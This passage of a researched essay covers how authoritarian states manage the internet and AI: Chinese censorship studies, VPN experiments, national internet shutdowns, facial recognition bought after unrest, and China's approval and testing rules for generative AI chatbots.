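In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors delete attacks on the government. They copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. They covered 85 topics in the first half of 2011 and later added more, for a total of over 11 million posts. Censors removed about 13%, mostly by hand and within a day.

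A topic's apparent political sensitivity was a poor guide to how often censors removed posts about it. They removed 24% of posts on topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive and 16 or 17% of posts on other topics, which included a popular video game.

Censorship depended much more on whether people were gathering, or might gather, than on whether posts criticised the government. King and colleagues identified 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each. When the event was a protest or something else that could bring a crowd together, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. When it was a government policy or ordinary news, the share hardly changed. Censors deleted posts supporting the government as well as posts criticising it.

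Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation, and censors removed many posts about the rumour. On a local site in the same province, they removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government also supported. The apparent reason was that he had once organized more than 400 people into an association.

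These patterns could have been misleading, because many sites review posts before publishing them. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 original posts about protests and ordinary policy, some praising the government and some attacking it. Writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Attacking the government instead of praising it made no clear difference, even when posts named leaders.

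The team also set up a Chinese discussion site, closed to outsiders, and asked the software company's support staff how to satisfy the authorities. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. Companies could choose among many filtering methods, and King and colleagues suspect the government was encouraging them to compete at censorship.

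Tolerating complaints makes sense as an answer to Wintrobe's problem. The Chinese government can learn which officials to replace by reading the many angry posts about a corrupt mayor, but many posts organizing a protest outside his office would be dangerous.

The finding does not account for what people were too frightened to write, or for any arrests the government may have made over the posts it cared about most. Two other political scientists, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky, objected in 2019 that officials had invited much of the tolerated criticism through public consultations. The data come from 2011 and 2013. Controls have tightened considerably under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in late 2012, and criticizing Xi himself is now very risky.

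### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) divides methods of control into three kinds. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they write or read. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people don't come across material the regime dislikes.

China uses the threat of punishment mostly against people with an audience. Under a legal ruling of September 2013, someone who posts a false and defamatory claim can go to prison for up to three years if 500 people repost it. China also floods social media with favorable posts, largely written by government employees. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017, partly from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office, that these employees wrote about 448 million posts a year. Most of the posts praised China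 or the party and avoided arguments.

The friction of getting around censorship affects nearly everyone. A Chinese reader can get past the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that sends traffic through a computer abroad. When Chen and Yang began their research in 2015, no law explicitly regulated VPNs, and many cost only a few dollars a month. Businesses relied on them, which is presumably why the government disrupted the cheaper ones only at tense moments, such as the annual meeting of parliament. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

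Roberts argues that small obstacles work because most people aren't looking for political news. If a page loads slowly, they go to another one and may not realize that a censor was involved. A ban backed by threats would make people more curious and more angry.

### Giving students the uncensored internet

If friction is what keeps people from foreign news, removing it should have a large effect. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,476 students in Beijing who had no VPN. Starting in late 2015, they gave 963 of them a fast VPN free for 18 months and, with the students' knowledge, recorded which foreign sites they visited.

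Free access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students never used it. Among those who received no further encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to reach foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

The researchers also encouraged 650 of the 963 students to look at foreign news. For two months, these students received newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, they could take four short quizzes, earning $2.50 for each correct answer, and could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Their time reading that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week and stayed up after the quizzes ended. About 23% of these newly exposed readers later paid to keep their access.

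Reading the news changed the students' opinions. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, expected slower economic growth and reported 21% less trust in the government. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to say they would protest.

The students seem to have lacked interest because they underestimated how valuable foreign news would be to them. Fear is a poor explanation. Before the experiment, about 69% told Chen and Yang directly that they did not trust the central government, and the share was almost exactly the same when a survey technique concealed individual answers.

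News also travelled slowly between students. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. If each informed student had three close friends and a 12.7 percent chance of informing each one, a hundred readers would inform about 38 friends, who would inform about 15 more, and the news would stop spreading after roughly 160 people knew it. If each had eight close friends, it would keep spreading. This is a simplification, but Chen and Yang's own calculations similarly suggest that censorship could survive if many more students had access, but not if all of them had access and a reason to use it.

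The students attended universities in the capital and were surely more curious about foreign news than most people in the country, so their indifference is striking. Their reaction to the quizzes may not be typical, though.

### The day China blocked Instagram

Friction, which makes information harder to reach, works less well when a government imposes it suddenly. In late September 2014, protesters demanding freer elections occupied streets in Hong Kong, and on 29 September the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. Millions of people there used it, mostly for pictures of friends and celebrities.

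Research cited by Chen and Yang tracked these users through posts marked with their location. About 53% kept posting from mainland China, which was now possible only through a VPN. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in one day.

A VPN also let them reach everything else the firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China increased more than sixfold that day. At first the new users mainly followed entertainers, but within a couple of days they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views, many of them on pages about Chinese leaders and the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

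The block still worked in a narrow sense, since nearly half of the users gave up Instagram. But it also led several million people, most of whom had shown no interest in politics, to learn how to get around the firewall. A government can avoid this problem by blocking a foreign service before it becomes popular and making sure there is a domestic substitute.

### Where access did hurt governments

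In other countries, the internet has reduced support for governments. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), matched the spread of fast mobile networks to surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as mobile internet arrived. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet, and did not fall where the government censored the internet. Shultz was therefore right about governments that allow the internet and do nothing else.

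*Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, studies the Russian protests that began in December 2011, when crowds in many cities accused the government of rigging a parliamentary election. Cities with more users of VK, Russia's largest social network, had more protests, but they might have been more rebellious anyway. To isolate VK's effect, the researchers used a chance difference in where the network first spread. VK's founder launched it among his fellow students in St Petersburg, who then brought in friends from their home towns. VK therefore spread earlier in towns that happened to send students there while he was studying than in towns that sent them a few years before or after.

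Using this accident, they estimated that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. But VK also seems to have increased support for the government, which suggests that it helped people who were already unhappy to coordinate, rather than making more people unhappy. Chinese censors were also concentrating on this kind of coordination.

*From the web to the streets* (Ruijgrok, 2017) reports a similar pattern across countries. Internet use made protests more likely in authoritarian states but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely.

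These results are compatible with Rød and Weidmann's finding that the internet did not bring democracy, because most protests do not remove anyone from power. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, within months of the Russian demonstrations. By 2014, VK's founder had left the company and businessmen close to the Kremlin controlled it.

Even China's censorship system can fail for a few days. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and videos spread faster than censors could delete them. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The police soon cleared the streets, but in December the government abandoned most of its restrictions, which by then were severely straining the economy.

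### North Korea and Cuba

North Korea comes closest to refusing the internet outright. Ordinary people may use only a domestic network called Kwangmyong, which has approved websites and no link to the outside world. Several million North Koreans have mobile phones, but they can't use them to reach the internet or call abroad. Investigators who examined smuggled devices found software that blocks unapproved files and takes screenshots that the owner can't delete.

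North Korea's government uses the internet eagerly but reserves it for itself. Selected officials and researchers have access, as do state hackers, who are among the world's most successful thieves. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025 to North Korean hackers. The regime's foreign enemies give it a reason to train hackers, but not to give ordinary people access.

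Cuba restricted internet access for two decades before opening mobile internet to the public in December 2018. The government faced no new military threat, but it needed money, and its telephone monopoly earned foreign currency from relatives abroad who paid for Cubans' phone credit. In July 2021, live videos helped a protest near Havana spread across the island within hours, and the authorities cut the connection. They soon restored it, which suggests that they still preferred to have the internet despite the danger it posed to them.

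### Two days offline in Afghanistan

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that rules Afghanistan, banned the internet for almost everyone in 2001, near the end of its first period in power. When it returned to power in 2021, the country had mobile networks and thousands of kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

In mid-September 2025 the Taliban cut fibre-optic service in several Afghan provinces. A spokesman for the northern province of Balkh said the aim was to prevent immorality. On 29 September almost the whole country lost both internet and telephone service. Airlines cancelled flights, banks could not process payments and aid agencies lost touch with their staff. Girls whom the Taliban had shut out of secondary school lost their online lessons.

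Service returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours. Taliban officials denied banning the internet and blamed worn-out cables. That explanation fits poorly with what provincial officials had said two weeks earlier. The BBC reported, citing a source close to the government, that the prime minister had ordered the reconnection.

The Taliban's 2025 internet shutdown is one of the clearest recent attempts to block a general-purpose technology, and no foreign rival ended it. The government, trade and banking all depended on the network, so an autocrat without enemies would have met the same difficulty. But the Taliban were trying to remove something the country already relied on. Never allowing the internet would have been much easier, because keeping it out would not have disrupted anything.

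### Shutdowns in Iran and Russia

Governments that cut the internet usually say they are protecting the country, and sometimes they are. The best way to judge this claim is to look at when they cut access and exactly what they cut.

In June 2025, Iran cut off almost all access to the outside internet for part of the 12 days when Israel was bombing the country. Officials said they were defending against cyberattacks and against drones that used the network. They had some grounds for this, since hackers had just attacked a large Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. The shutdown also kept Iranians from sharing news about the strikes, so fear of unrest at home may have played a part alongside the real military reason.

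Iran's authorities cut the internet connection again on 8 January 2026, although no foreign army was attacking. Protests over a collapsing currency had been growing since late December, and security forces killed thousands of people over the following days while very little news got out. Officials blamed terrorists directed from abroad. Iran had also shut down the internet in November 2019, when protests broke out over fuel prices. Both of these shutdowns began with unrest at home, whereas another before January 2026 had begun with a foreign attack. The authorities imposed a further shutdown after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026.

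In Russia the motives are more complicated. From May 2025, regional authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet, and a Russian monitoring project counted about 2,100 shutdowns in July alone. The official reason was that Ukrainian drones could use mobile networks to navigate. This is plausible, because Ukraine was striking targets deep inside Russia and most home connections kept working.

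But in the same months the government took other measures that offered no defense against drones. In August 2025 it restricted voice calls on the foreign-based messaging services WhatsApp and Telegram, saying it was fighting fraud and terrorism. From September, new phones had to come with MAX, a state-promoted domestic messenger. Officials also drew up a list of approved Russian services that would keep working during shutdowns. In February 2026 Russia blocked WhatsApp altogether, and the next month the mobile shutdowns reached central Moscow. The shutdowns probably began because of the war, but the war also gave the government a chance to move people onto services it could monitor.

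Democracies cut the internet too. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. India imposed 84 of them, just behind Myanmar's military government with 85.

### Who can filter and who can only switch off

Simple filtering is cheap. Rød and Weidmann cite a survey that found political or social censorship online in 28 of 34 autocracies. Uzbekistan filtered extensively, though it was poorer than the average autocracy. But few governments can keep the network running through a crisis while blocking only the parts that threaten them.

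China can usually censor specific content without shutting down the internet because international traffic passes through a few gateways and Chinese companies run the main platforms. Those companies employ people who can delete posts about a protest in one city and leave everything else alone. Even so, after riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the government cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months.

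Russia had difficulty building an internet censorship system because it started late. By the 2010s it had thousands of internet providers, and its citizens were used to foreign services. When the government tried to block Telegram in 2018, it disrupted shops and banks that shared internet addresses with the app, while Telegram kept working. The government gave up in 2020. By then a new law required providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment, which has made more recent blocks much more effective.

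Iran has spent years building a domestic network for banking, government services and local apps, so it can cut off the global internet and keep part of the economy working. These shutdowns still do heavy damage, because many small businesses sell through Instagram or work for customers abroad.

A government without filters or domestic platforms has to accept the risk or cut everyone off. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, shut down the internet in January 2011. The shutdown lasted five days and cost at least $90 million, the OECD estimated. It also sent people into the streets to find out what was happening. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo while the network was down. Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began.

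The Taliban seem to have learned a similar lesson. About a week after reconnecting Afghanistan to the internet, they began restricting content on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat instead.

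## Surveillance AI in China

Autocrats had to find ways to filter the internet or switch it off before they could feel safe with it. They have had less reason to worry about facial recognition software, which matches a face on camera to a photograph in a database. Chinese police buy more of it after protests, and there is some evidence that it helps prevent further protests.

### From protest to purchase

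In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the companies that sell it then develop more products.

The researchers took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a new policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. To measure purchases, the researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 from police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

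Beraja and colleagues then followed each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the counties around it, over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (about 18 more incidents in a quarter), security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were probably reacting to it.

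A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so the researchers also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest. A storm can keep protesters at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings people out. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local weather was therefore a partly random reason why some cities had unrest and others did not. When the researchers counted only the unrest that weather predicted, the effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24, which is probably the safer figure.

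### Did the software reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduced unrest when the weather favoured it. A simple comparison between places could make the software look as if it caused unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Where police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase in unrest during such weather was about a quarter smaller. High-resolution cameras alone made no difference, but where police had bought both the cameras and the software, the increase was less than half as large.

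Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, and a police force that bought a lot of software may also have recruited informers or jailed organizers. The researchers checked some of these possibilities. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result does not simply come from well-run cities that adopt new technology readily. Controlling for police hiring also hardly changed the result. The estimate for software alone is still imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

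News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors the news. Police who can identify protesters may also be better at hiding protests from journalists. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that the study's counts of unrest are close to those of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Their claim about censorship is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors concentrated on posts about protests.

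Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. Surveillance could still be reducing protest even as the total rises. If grievances grew enough to produce 50% more protests, and software prevented a quarter of all protests, the number would still rise by about 12%.

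### What the suppliers gained

Companies also developed more software after winning police contracts. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contracts, the companies had not been growing unusually fast.

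Police contracts give a company money and can also give it access to huge collections of faces and video, which it can use to improve products for other customers. Companies that won police contracts in places with unrest developed about ten more products than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in similar places. When the researchers controlled for company size and contract value, the gap fell to four and was no longer clearly different from zero. They think this control removes part of the real effect, because money is one way a contract helps a company.

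Police contracts from places with less unrest increased commercial software by a similar amount. Protest therefore seems to have helped the industry by making police spend more, rather than through anything special about the software they ordered. Most of the new products were modest improvements. Because the study covers only facial-recognition companies, it can't show whether police money drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

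Unlike the technologies in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, facial recognition seems to strengthen a ruler directly. Unrest leads police to buy it, the purchases make later unrest less likely, and the suppliers use the proceeds to develop more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly because of repression.

### Where to set the alarm

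Facial recognition works best when police already know whom they want. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) explains that finding unknown opponents before they act is much harder. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which police act. With a lower threshold, police miss fewer real opponents but harass more harmless people.

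The problem is worst when real opponents are rare. The table describes a city of one million people in which 100, or one in 10,000, are plotting against the government. The first row uses Anastasopoulos and Lian's example of a system that correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. The other two rows use invented figures to show the effect of raising the threshold.

| Threshold | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
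|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that better computers can't solve this problem. A more accurate system could catch 99 plotters while flagging only 100 harmless people, and many rulers would welcome that. Even the low threshold might be practical. If an officer spent an hour checking each of the 10,098 people flagged, the checks would take about six officers one year. An hour might not be enough to expose a careful plotter, but the police would have cut their list of suspects by 99%.

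The argument about behaviour is more convincing. People who know what the system looks for leave their phones at home or talk in code, so a model trained on past plotters may miss new ones. Local officials also distort the data, hiding trouble when their superiors want calm and exaggerating it when they want vigilance. The companies that sell the systems have reasons to overstate how well the systems work.

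Officials can also misuse a system that works as designed. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a phone code that turned red if they were an infection risk and had to stay at home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. This may have kept some protesters away, but it showed people across the country that local officials would abuse a public health system.

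How much a ruler minds flagging harmless people depends on who those people are. In Xinjiang, the authorities combined phone tracking, biometric data and risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and detained hundreds of thousands of people. They evidently accepted flagging a great many harmless people. Doing the same to the Han majority, which supplies most of the country's soldiers and officials, would be much more dangerous for the party.

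### Frightened people and bad data

Predictive systems are also subject to Wintrobe's problem that frightened people hide their opinions. Chinese censorship now reaches even messages between colleagues, as an example in Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) shows. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. When a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, it never arrived.

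Censorship software learns what to block from examples, but people who fear censorship post few of them. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested it using 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a Chinese company's model for rating political sensitivity. Censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most. Training it on more censored posts barely helped.

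Training the censorship software on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor, helped considerably. Chinese censors may therefore benefit from free speech abroad. A world government like the one Caplan imagined would have no free countries to get such data from, so its censorship software might work less well. Since Yang's tests, companies have trained newer language models on text from many countries, which may have eased the problem for China.

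However, bad information doesn't necessarily make a ruler less safe. Gehlbach and colleagues show why in their model of Wintrobe's dilemma. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. If an unpopular ruler has only a 20% chance of drawing one, a cheering crowd raises the chance that this ruler is popular to 77%. If fear raises that 20% to 80%, a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular only to 45%.

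A very repressive ruler therefore learns little from a cheering crowd, but can cheaply send out the security forces as a precaution, which always works in the model. A less repressive ruler might avoid that expense by trusting the crowd, and sometimes be wrong, as Ceaușescu was in 1989. If AI makes crackdowns cheaper, it could protect a ruler even if it doesn't reveal what people think.

### What surveillance does to trust

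Surveillance could still weaken a government by making people resent it, but the evidence from China is mixed. *Fear of nothing to hide?* reports, based on a national survey, that government facial-recognition cameras did not make people more worried about their privacy. In an experiment with Chinese college students, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance damaged the regime's legitimacy less than human surveillance did, probably because no person intrudes on anyone's private life. Both kinds discouraged political participation. A government that replaces informers with cameras may therefore get the same obedience with less resentment.

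But people may tolerate surveillance partly because they don't know much about it. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a survey experiment with 50 additional interviews, Chinese citizens read about their government's digital surveillance and censorship. Reading this made them only slightly more angry or afraid, but it greatly reduced their positive feelings. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, likewise argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether they realize the state means to control them.

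It is also unclear what Chinese survey respondents mean when they say they trust the government. Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, thinks they are expressing a hope that the government will treat them well, since they cannot withdraw their trust through elections. If so, the party could learn little from high levels of reported trust about how people would behave in a crisis.

### Fewer soldiers, more engineers

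Even a well-informed dictator needs people to carry out orders. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) argues that this need helped create modern democracy. Rulers wanted mass armies, educated workers and taxes to pay for wars, and they often gave people the vote in return. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, rulers would have less reason to share power or to continue sharing it.

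Von Knebel compares this future to the Gulf monarchies, where rulers' oil income depends little on their citizens' work. These rulers can buy support with public services while allowing few political rights. The comparison is useful, but the history behind the argument is less certain. Few countries have been democracies for long, and wars, economic growth and fear of revolution often happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led rulers to share power.

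Feldstein points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that automation would also make a ruler less dependent on subordinates who might be disloyal. China shows small signs of this change. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Machines are still far from replacing the people a dictator depends on. Carrozza and colleagues note that China's digital surveillance works alongside neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Iran's government had AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but huge crowds still protested in January 2026, and the regime survived because armed men were willing to shoot.

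Replacing soldiers with machines would also make a ruler less vulnerable to mass disobedience but more vulnerable to the few insiders who build and run the machines. Suppose 1,000 soldiers guard a palace and each has a 1% chance of disobeying an order. About ten will disobey and the other 990 will carry out the order, though real soldiers influence one another, so a mutiny is more likely than this suggests. Suppose instead that 20 engineers run an automated force, and any one of them could disable it or turn it on the ruler. If each has the same 1% chance of being disloyal, there is an 18% chance that at least one is.

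A ruler could reduce this risk by making engineers check one another's work or by requiring several of them to approve any change. But this would take more skilled engineers, and Von Knebel writes that talent is still a bottleneck in AI and that Chinese companies have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. AI may eventually do more of the engineering work, which would leave the ruler depending on even fewer people, or on the AI systems themselves.

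Companies gain some bargaining power as well. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government has a reason not to seize surveillance software companies if it keeps needing new software from them. This protection has limits. Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after angering the party. Governments that import Chinese surveillance systems have less control over their suppliers, but they can buy in a few years what China took decades to build.

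### Who controls the cameras

Protesters could also use facial recognition, for example to identify masked officers from photographs of the police. In China, however, the state holds the identity photographs, controls the main camera networks and can prevent anyone else from building a rival system. Photocopiers were similarly useful to the Soviet state when locked in its offices, but would have threatened it if dissidents had kept them at home. Whether a technology threatens a regime therefore depends largely on who controls it, and rulers have reason to promote technologies they expect to keep control of.

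They don't need a foreign rival to have this reason. Beraja and colleagues' method removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole of China in a given quarter, such as worsening relations with the United States. Foreign rivalry therefore can't easily explain why police in one city bought more facial recognition than police elsewhere just after a local protest. The domestic motive is also a large one. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. (The real military budget was probably higher, and internal security includes ordinary policing.)

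Rivalry with other countries may help explain why Chinese police had such a large AI industry to buy from, since the government's 2017 national AI plan treated AI as a field of international competition. But police contracts also gave that industry money and data, which it used to develop new products for the police and other customers. Even without foreign rivals, the government would have faced protests, and its police would have had reason to buy better software.

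## China's rules for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, is riskier for the party than facial recognition because the public uses it too. A chatbot composes a new answer to every question, so its makers can't check in advance everything it might write about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping.

The Chinese government has approved more than a thousand generative AI services. It tests what they write about politics before the public can use them, and it leaves laboratories largely free to build better ones.

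### Promotion first, controls later

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The plan can't have caused all of that increase, because it was published halfway through 2017. The State Council also set a timetable for writing AI rules, but ministries wrote hardly any for several years.

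*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces the first binding rules to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps used algorithms to choose news stories for each reader. Readers of these apps saw different stories, whereas a party newspaper can put the same story in front of everyone.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of trending topics by hand. Officials added clauses about other grievances, such as the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers. According to an overview of Chinese AI law by the law firm Han Kun (2026), the rules also ban platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unfairly different prices, and require them to let users turn off personalized recommendations.

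The "positive energy" rule is too vague to enforce, but the rules also created a registry of algorithms that the government has used ever since. A company must file an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, if it could influence public opinion or has "social mobilization capabilities". The company must explain how it trained the algorithm and assess the security risks. The mobilization test fits King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors worried more about crowds than about criticism.

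Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. They require companies to label realistic fakes, check users' real names and file their algorithms. Officials call the technology "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent had promoted because "deepfakes" sounded alarming. The CAC and two ministries finished these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT.

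### The draft of April 2023 and the rules of July

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares it with the draft, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

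| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the mainland public | Services to the mainland public only, with an exemption for organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Truth of answers | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
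| Training data | Providers ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve data in these respects |
| Political content | Content reflects "Socialist Core Values" and contains nothing on a list of banned subjects | Providers and users uphold the same values, with a very similar list |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that could influence opinion or mobilize people |
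| Users' identity | Providers require real names | No such clause, though other laws still require real names |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines beyond those in other laws |

No company could have met the draft's requirements on truthfulness. A chatbot learns from billions of pages and produces likely sequences of words, so its makers can't guarantee that the pages or the answers are accurate. Scholars held meetings and published proposed amendments, and companies lobbied quietly. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March, was especially active. In the final version, the agencies replaced most of the required guarantees with requirements that companies make an effort.

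The political clause changed much less. The agencies removed a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order" and added a ban on damaging the national image. They left in place the bans on inciting subversion and separatism. So under pressure from industry, the government dropped demands that would have kept Chinese chatbots off the market, but it retained nearly all of those that protect the party.

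The July rules also made clear that generative AI needs government approval only if it is offered to the public. The draft had left this unclear, because the Chinese wording of its first clause could cover either all research or only research on products for the public. Under the final rules, a laboratory can train a model of any size without filing it with the government, and the police or the army can use it, as long as nobody offers it to the public.

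At the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to everyone.

### How a chatbot passes the test

A chatbot's maker has to test it before the CAC accepts it. A national technical committee set out the method in February 2024, in a document that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with nearly the same tests, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to write this standard.

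Both documents list 31 risks. The first eight concern socialist values and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and serious inaccuracy in services such as medical advice.

The company first samples each source of training data, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. If it uses foreign data, it has to combine them "reasonably" with domestic data. Allowing foreign text probably helps the censors, since Yang found that censorship software improved when trained on posts from outside China.

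The company then writes three sets of test questions. The first contains at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke bad answers, the second at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third at least 500 that it should answer. It needs these results:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
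| Answers to provocative questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can meet the 90% mark while giving 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions. That is surprisingly lenient, but the test measures the model's raw output, and companies also run software that checks what users type. If further filters hypothetically caught nine in ten of the bad answers, only ten of the 1,000 would reach users.

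A company could easily pass the second-to-last test by making its chatbot refuse any question that mentioned the party, but it would then fail the last one. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer, and these have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The government evidently wants chatbots to discuss Chinese politics in an approved way.

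The exam is probably easier than it appears from the numbers, because companies write their own questions. As a safeguard, the 2024 document requires a company that does its own assessment to have the report signed by the people responsible for the company, for safety and for legal matters, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. The CAC's own teams also examine models, concentrating on politically sensitive questions. The 2025 standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it when they handle filings. In its introduction, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models.

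### A thousand approved services

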